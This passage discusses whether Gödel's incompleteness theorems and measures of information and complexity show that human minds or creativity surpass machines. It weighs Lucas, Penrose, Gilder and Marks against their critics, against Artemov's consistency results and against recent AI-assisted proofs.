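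Gödel reached a conclusion close to Benacerraf's in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve by any method. Suppose a mind proves only truths and has the mathematical powers of a machine with formal system F. Then the mind cannot refute the Gödel sentence of F, because the sentence is true, and cannot prove it, because F does not prove it. No other human method would help, because F already includes them all. Such a problem can be as elementary as whether a certain polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

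Both halves of Gödel's disjunction could be true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not think his theorem proved it. According to Penrose, Gödel could not rule out a "theorem-proving machine" that matched human mathematical insight and that people might discover but be unable to prove sound. Deriving Lucas's conclusion from the disjunction requires showing that no problem is absolutely unsolvable for people, which nobody has done.

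### Turing: people make mistakes too

Turing had discussed the argument in 1950, and Lucas quotes his answer. Turing accepted that every machine answers some questions wrongly or not at all, but said that people often give wrong answers too. He added that a person who stumps one machine has won only a "petty triumph" over that machine. Lucas agrees that the triumph is petty but thinks it is enough, because he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better.

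Human mistakes still pose a problem for Lucas's argument, because Gödel's theorem does not stop a machine that sometimes contradicts itself from asserting its own Gödel sentence. Lucas answers that people are fallible rather than inconsistent, because they withdraw a claim when they notice a contradiction. He holds that the theorem would still apply to a machine that corrected itself this way, but Putnam disagrees.

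The mathematics supports Putnam. Lucas himself discusses a machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that adopts unproven statements as axioms and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Such a machine could start with Peano arithmetic (PA) and go through all the statements of arithmetic in order, provisionally accepting each one while continually searching for contradictions. Whenever it finds one, it replaces the latest statement involved with its negation and reconsiders all the statements after that. If PA is consistent, the machine switches between any given statement and its negation only finitely many times, and the set of statements it ultimately accepts is both consistent and complete.

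Gödel's theorem allows this because no program can list the statements the machine finally settles on. The machine can never determine that it won't revise a statement again, so it cannot identify which statements are final. A program can list everything the machine ever outputs, but that list contains contradictions.

Lucas worried that a machine of this kind might settle on a falsehood, such as the negation of PA's Gödel sentence. He was right to worry, because a theorem of Tarski's implies that no such procedure can end up with exactly the truths of arithmetic. The machine must therefore get some statements permanently wrong. But nobody has shown that people, given unlimited time, would get them all right.

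Penrose replies that individual errors are irrelevant to his argument, because mathematicians can correct them and he is concerned with what people could perceive in principle. He grants that actual mathematicians might be computational even if their ideal is not, but asks how they could then approximate it. The self-correcting machine is one example of a computer doing something like this. Each of its steps is computable, although no program can compute the opinions it converges on. Putnam adds that an ideal mathematician is a standard for judging actual ones, and that physics does not have to explain why a program cannot capture a standard.

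### Franzén: thought has no axioms

Franzén objects that Gödel's theorem does not apply to human thought, because human thought has no formally defined axioms or rules. This does not answer Lucas, who agrees that the mind is not a formal system. Lucas applies the theorem to the machine that his opponent says Lucas is. If a machine prints theorems, some formal system proves the same ones, as Benacerraf accepts. A mechanist therefore cannot refute Lucas just by saying that people have no axioms.

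Chalmers gives a version of the objection that a mechanist can use. A computer simulation of a brain might take in a statement, run for a long time and answer "yes" or "no". Mathematicians can construct a set of axioms and rules that gives the same answers, but the rules may be as complicated as the simulation, so that nobody could see they were valid just by looking at them. This defeats Penrose's argument that people would recognize the rules of their own reasoning as sound.

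In his 1968 paper, Lucas comes somewhat closer to Franzén's position. He writes that a rational person's output is at least a series of formal systems, since people replace a system when they find a contradiction in it. He adds that no one can formalize the principle behind these replacements. A mechanist would deny this, and Lucas supports it only with the Gödelian argument again.

### Chalmers: certainty about one's own soundness

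Chalmers thinks Penrose's "suppose I am F" argument avoids the obvious flaws of Lucas's. But he objects to its premise that mathematicians know with certainty that their own reasoning is sound. Using an idea from Daryl McCullough, he shows that this premise can produce a contradiction by itself.

Suppose a reasoner can do arithmetic, draws simple inferences, knows what it believes and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. Gödel's method yields a sentence S equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe S".

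1. The reasoner sees that if it believed S, it would also believe that it does not believe S, because of the equivalence.
2. It would believe that it does believe S as well, since it knows its own beliefs. Its beliefs would then be inconsistent.
3. It is certain that they are consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe S.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so it now believes S, and its beliefs are inconsistent after all.

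The argument does not depend on the reasoner being a machine. So when Penrose's mathematician reaches a contradiction, it may come from the certainty that human reasoning is sound rather than from the supposition "I am F".

Penrose replies that the contradiction disappears if one considers only claims that a particular computation never stops. He imagines a reasoner that, like a Turing oracle, asserts such a claim exactly when it is true. This reasoner can privately believe that all its assertions are true. It never has to assert or deny S, because S is about its beliefs, not a computation.

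The example is consistent, but the reasoner in it is not a machine. The restriction does not help a machine. The claim that a program never wrongly asserts that a computation runs forever is true exactly when a second program, written to search for such a mistake, never stops. So the machine's own soundness is one of the claims Penrose still allows, and by Gödel's second theorem a sound machine with enough arithmetic cannot prove it. Penrose has shown that a reasoner beyond all machines could trust itself completely, but not that mathematicians are such reasoners.

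He also warns that if mathematical reasoning were unsound, all of science would collapse. Chalmers thinks this reasoning may well be sound, but that people cannot know it is with the certainty Penrose needs.

### Whether arithmetic can verify its own consistency

Lucas thought it significant that a consistent machine cannot assert its own consistency, because he expected a self-conscious mind to be able to reflect on itself in this way. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a different sense, and that this undermines the Lucas–Penrose argument.

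The usual consistency statement, Con(PA), is a single formula saying that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Artemov replaces it with an infinite list of statements: that 0 does not encode such a proof, that 1 does not, and so on. If PA is consistent, it can prove each of these by checking the number in question. What Artemov adds is a single program that produces a PA proof of the statement for any given number, together with a proof in PA that the program always succeeds. He calls this combination a selector proof. Given a number that encodes a PA proof, the program works roughly as follows:

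1. It measures how complex the formulas in the proof are.
2. It writes down a definition of truth that works for formulas up to that complexity. (PA cannot define truth for all its formulas at once.)
3. It shows that the axioms used in the proof are true by this definition and that each step preserves truth.
4. Since 0 = 1 is false by the same definition, the proof does not end in 0 = 1.

Gödel's second theorem still holds, so PA does not prove Con(PA). PA can prove that every statement on the list has a proof, but concluding from this that they are all true requires that PA's proofs be reliable, which PA cannot prove in general. The theorem also rules out any selector proof of PA's consistency that PA can show to use only a finite part of its axioms. Artemov's program needs stronger and stronger induction axioms as the formulas become more complex. PA also cannot give a selector proof of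 the consistency of PA + Con(PA), or of any stronger system.

Artemov argues that his list expresses what Hilbert meant by consistency, and that Con(PA) is stronger, in the sense that PA cannot derive it from the list. But the two do not differ for the ordinary whole numbers, where Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent.

A selector proof does not by itself justify trusting a system, either. Artemov describes a worthless program that first checks whether its input encodes a proof of 0 = 1. If so, it uses that contradiction to "prove" that the input does not encode one. PA can also verify that this program always succeeds. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring that a selector proof come from an informal argument that is convincing on its own. His own argument meets this requirement, but it uses PA's axioms, so it would not reassure someone who doubted them.

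Artemov's result weakens Lucas's contrast between minds that can reflect on their own reasoning and machines that cannot. It does not refute the main argument, which needs only one truth that F cannot prove. Con(F) is still such a truth whenever F is consistent and has enough arithmetic. If people could know Con(F) for every consistent F that might represent them, they would still surpass every such machine. Putnam's and Benacerraf's objections are more damaging because they give reasons to doubt that people can know Con(F) in every such case.

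## Whether a deterministic machine can create something new

Gilder also argues that machines cannot be minds because they cannot create. In the 2018 interview quoted by Econlib, he cited Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, for the idea that "information is surprise". He said that creativity always surprises people, whereas "a surprise in a machine is a breakdown".

*Gaming AI* also cites Robert Marks and Chaitin. Marks, an engineer whose own book on the subject was published by the Discovery Institute, holds that human creativity is "non-algorithmic". According to Mind Matters, Gilder concludes that computer networks should be judged by how readily they use unexpected contributions from free human minds. Gilder credits Chaitin with a mathematics of creativity, built on Gödel's theorem, in which creativity consists of unexpected, high-entropy bits. The Independent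 Institute's reviewer finds Gilder's arguments generally sound but complains that he never explains the one based on Chaitin, and calls such haste the book's greatest flaw.

Newness could be measured by Shannon information, which is how unexpected a message is, or by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the message.

### Surprise depends on the receiver

In Shannon's theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and a certain event carries none. Someone who treats the digits of π as random gives each digit a probability of 1/10, so each carries about 3.3 bits. A short program can print all the same digits, and they carry no information for someone who has already seen its output, because that person knows what each digit will be.

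A deterministic machine can surprise anyone who doesn't already know what it will do. Its program and input determine its output, but often the only practical way to find out that output is to run the program.

In *Non-Computable You*, Marks (2022) describes a project for the US Office of Naval Research in which he and a colleague had a computer search through thousands of possible rules for a simulated swarm of prey, looking for those that kept the swarm alive longest. Under the winning rules, one animal led all the predators in circles while the others huddled in a corner. When the predators finally killed it, another took its place. Nobody had written this strategy into the code, and Marks calls it "a complete surprise". The program had done what its designers wanted, so the surprise was not a breakdown.

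Marks denies that the program was creative, because surprise is not the same as creativity. He is right that the two differ, since radio static is very surprising but not creative. Gilder needs only the weaker claim that creativity requires surprise, but he also needs machines to produce surprises only when they malfunction, and the swarm is a counterexample to that second claim.

### What a program cannot print

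Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, does not depend on anyone's expectations. Changing the programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount. The first million digits of π have low complexity because a short program can print them. Most strings have high complexity because there are too few short programs to print them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

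This measure sets a limit on what machines can produce. If a program runs without input and prints a string, the string's complexity cannot exceed the program's length, because complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. This is the most exact version of the idea that a machine cannot produce more than its programmer put in.

Chaitin connected this measure with incompleteness. In Chaitin (2023), in *Philosophical Mathematics*, he calls a program elegant if no shorter program in the same language has the same output. There are infinitely many elegant programs, because every possible output has at least one. But a formal system F that proves only true statements about elegance can identify only finitely many of them:

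1. Let N be the length of a program that lists the theorems of F.
2. Combine it with a search routine of length c to make a program B. B goes through the theorems until it finds one stating that some program P, longer than N + c, is elegant. It then runs P and prints P's output.
3. B has length N + c. If it ever found such a P, it would print P's output while being shorter than P. P would then not be elegant, and F would have proved something false.
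4. So F never proves that a program longer than N + c is elegant.

If the listing program takes 10,000 characters and the search routine 500, F cannot prove that any program longer than 10,500 characters is elegant. Similar reasoning shows that F cannot prove that any particular string is much more complex than F, although nearly all long strings are.

Chaitin's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about strings, but a machine can produce a string without proving anything about it. A computer that records a million coin tosses will almost certainly print a string that no much shorter program could produce. Neither the computer nor the person who tossed the coin can prove this. The limit is extreme for Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. If an N-bit program lists a formal system's theorems, the system can determine at most N +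 c binary digits of Ω. For one computer that Chaitin designed, c is 15,328. Nobody has shown that people can get around this limit.

### Chaitin's model of creativity

Chaitin tried to build a mathematical theory of creativity, though its subject is evolution. *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) models organisms as programs that print whole numbers, and a larger number means a fitter organism. Each mutation is itself a program that rewrites the organism, and a mutation n bits long has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Unlikely mutations therefore take many bits to describe, which may be what Gilder means by unexpected bits.

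Chaitin asked how long it would take to reach the largest number that any N-bit program can print. Exhaustive search takes about 2ᴺ attempts. If Chaitin chooses the mutations himself, the number of attempts grows in proportion to N. Random mutations that build on earlier successes take roughly N² attempts, which is much closer to deliberate design than to exhaustive search.

One footnote seems to support Gilder, although all the new material in Chaitin's model comes from random mutation and no mind is involved. No program can calculate these largest numbers for every N, and Chaitin describes evolution's success as evidence of creativity "that cannot be achieved mechanically". He explains that the model succeeds only because it uses a Turing oracle, which discards mutants that would run forever. He calls the work at best a sketch of a possible direction for a theory.

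His views on AI offer no clearer support. He endorsed Marks's book as a "well-reasoned rebuttal" of the idea that human beings are obsolete. But a year later, in *Philosophical Mathematics*, he wrote that artificial superintelligences had appeared on the horizon and that it had become a real possibility that silicon-based life would replace people.

### Whether complexity measures creativity

A page of random letters scores higher on both measures than a page of good poetry. In science, creativity often reduces complexity. Chaitin regards a theory as a compression of experience, and the best theory is the shortest program that reproduces the data. Marks's own examples of creativity include Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, which is valuable partly because it is short.

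The limit on complexity doesn't prevent a program from finding proofs, either. A program that searches through all possible proofs of a provable statement needs to contain only the axioms, a proof checker and the statement itself. The proof it prints therefore has low complexity, even if it is millions of lines long. For a hard theorem, this search would take far longer than the age of the universe, but neither measure takes running time into account.

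The limit also disappears once a program receives input, because coin tosses or data can supply any amount of complexity. Marks notes that all of Wikipedia made up only 3% of the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model. He also accepts that an algorithm can include random events, such as the dice throws in Monopoly, so the limit does not apply to every algorithm as he defines the term. Random input would not enable a program to solve the halting problem, but nobody has shown that creative work requires solving it.

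Marks argues more directly that creativity is "by definition non-algorithmic". This definition excludes machines, but it leaves open whether people are ever creative in that sense. His evidence is that great ideas often arrive in a flash. Gauss compared one of his to lightning, and Paul McCartney woke with the tune of "Yesterday" in his head, then spent about a month asking people whether they had heard it before. Such stories show that people cannot observe where their ideas come from. We would also expect this if the ideas came from unconscious processing, as the mathematician Jacques Hadamard believed, and such processing might be algorithmic.

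Marks also uses the Lovelace test, which the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed. A program passes if it does something that neither its programmers nor another expert can explain. Marks says AlphaGo failed despite playing a move its programmers had not expected, because they had trained it to play Go. He says it would have passed if it had beaten every opponent at Parcheesi without being programmed to play it. But if training is a sufficient explanation, the test excludes almost anything a trained system does, however original.

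### What AI systems have produced

Gilder describes AI as looking in a rearview mirror, because it learns from data about the past. Marks argues that creativity requires rejecting consensus, and that AI cannot get outside its data. In July 2026, however, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when polynomials can undo a transformation made by other polynomials. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the disproof. A colleague of Alpöge's suggested the problem, but the result went against what mathematicians had generally believed. A system that only repeated the consensus would have given the wrong answer.

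In August, a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function listed Claude as its author and credited it with the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Anthropic says the result was an unintended by-product of a request to attempt the Riemann hypothesis.

On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis itself, found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

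Alpöge contributed a good deal. He writes that he was working on combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided the work to the right analogous situation before Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example concerns multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at a single point. An earlier proof of a related theorem depends on multiplicity, but an equivalent for whole numbers is hard to find. Alpöge and Claude were considering a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which would imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of length about √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

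*Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, attributes Alpöge's success with AI partly to skill and partly to better models and more computing power, without claiming to know the proportions. Gilder could therefore say that the human partner supplied the creativity. This is harder to say of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of them came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for expert guidance along the way.

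Determinism makes no difference to whether a machine's proof is new. Language models usually generate text partly at random, but a computer can produce the random numbers by a fixed calculation from a recorded starting point. The whole run would then be deterministic, and a proof it produced would be just as new.

AI systems may be worse at other kinds of invention. A computer can check a proof exactly, whereas testing a new way to train AI models, for instance, takes slow and expensive experiments. But such a weakness would not support an argument from Gödel or Chaitin, because their theorems do not distinguish inventing a training method from inventing a proof.

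Gilder's recent evidence is out of date. Gilder (2026), in the book review *Freedom and the Future*, says that new skills require creativity, "measured by surprising anomalies". He cites the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test by the AI researcher François Chollet in which the solver works out the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples. Gilder writes that language models became ten thousand times larger between 2019 and 2024 while their scores stayed close to zero, with GPT-4 at around 5%. But in December 2024 Chollet reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet and his colleagues have since released harder versions of the test.

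### The need for an interpreter

Gilder could accept all these results and still deny that a machine created anything. His reasoning about the stones on a Go board implies that 17 million lines of Lean are only symbols until a person understands them.

People still have to interpret the Riemann proof. Experts had to judge whether the Lean statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, because a proof checker cannot decide that. The proof's ideas also need explaining. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that still relies on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove. Persiflage tells students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not a race to prove things first.

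However, this reply replaces the claim that machines cannot produce anything new with the claim that they do not understand what they produce. It also does not make the reader of a proof its creator, since a student can understand a proof by Gauss without having created it. Gilder would answer that Gauss also understood the proof, whereas Claude does not understand what it produces. That may be true, but it depends on Peirce's theory of meaning, and neither Shannon's measure nor Chaitin's theorem helps to establish it. Explaining the proof is not a purely human task either, since Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems.

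### A limit on systems that people trust

Arguments like Gödel's and Turing's do limit AI systems in other ways. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define strictly:

- An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- A group of people trust a system if they all assume that it is accurate.
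- A human-level system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop, and suppose for simplicity that A always finishes and uses no randomness. We can write a program R that runs A on R itself. If A answers that R always stops, R loops forever. If A gives any other answer, or no answer, R stops. An accurate A cannot answer that R always stops, because R would then loop forever. So R does stop, and anyone who trusts A can prove this, but A can never give that answer.

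A longer version of the proof covers systems that use randomness or may run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove similar results for planning, for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

The argument resembles Lucas's, but the human proof that R stops assumes that A is accurate, just as his assumed that a machine is consistent. If people are wrong to trust A, their proof fails. Panigrahy and Sharan state that they do not aim to separate AI in general from human reasoning. Another AI system could also assume that A is accurate and conclude that R stops.

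The result also does not limit systems whose output is sometimes false, such as current language models. It matters most for tools that people rely on never to be wrong, such as a program that checks whether other software is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their result to such safety properties. For any such checker, there is a safe program that it can never approve, even though people who trust the checker can prove that the program is safe.
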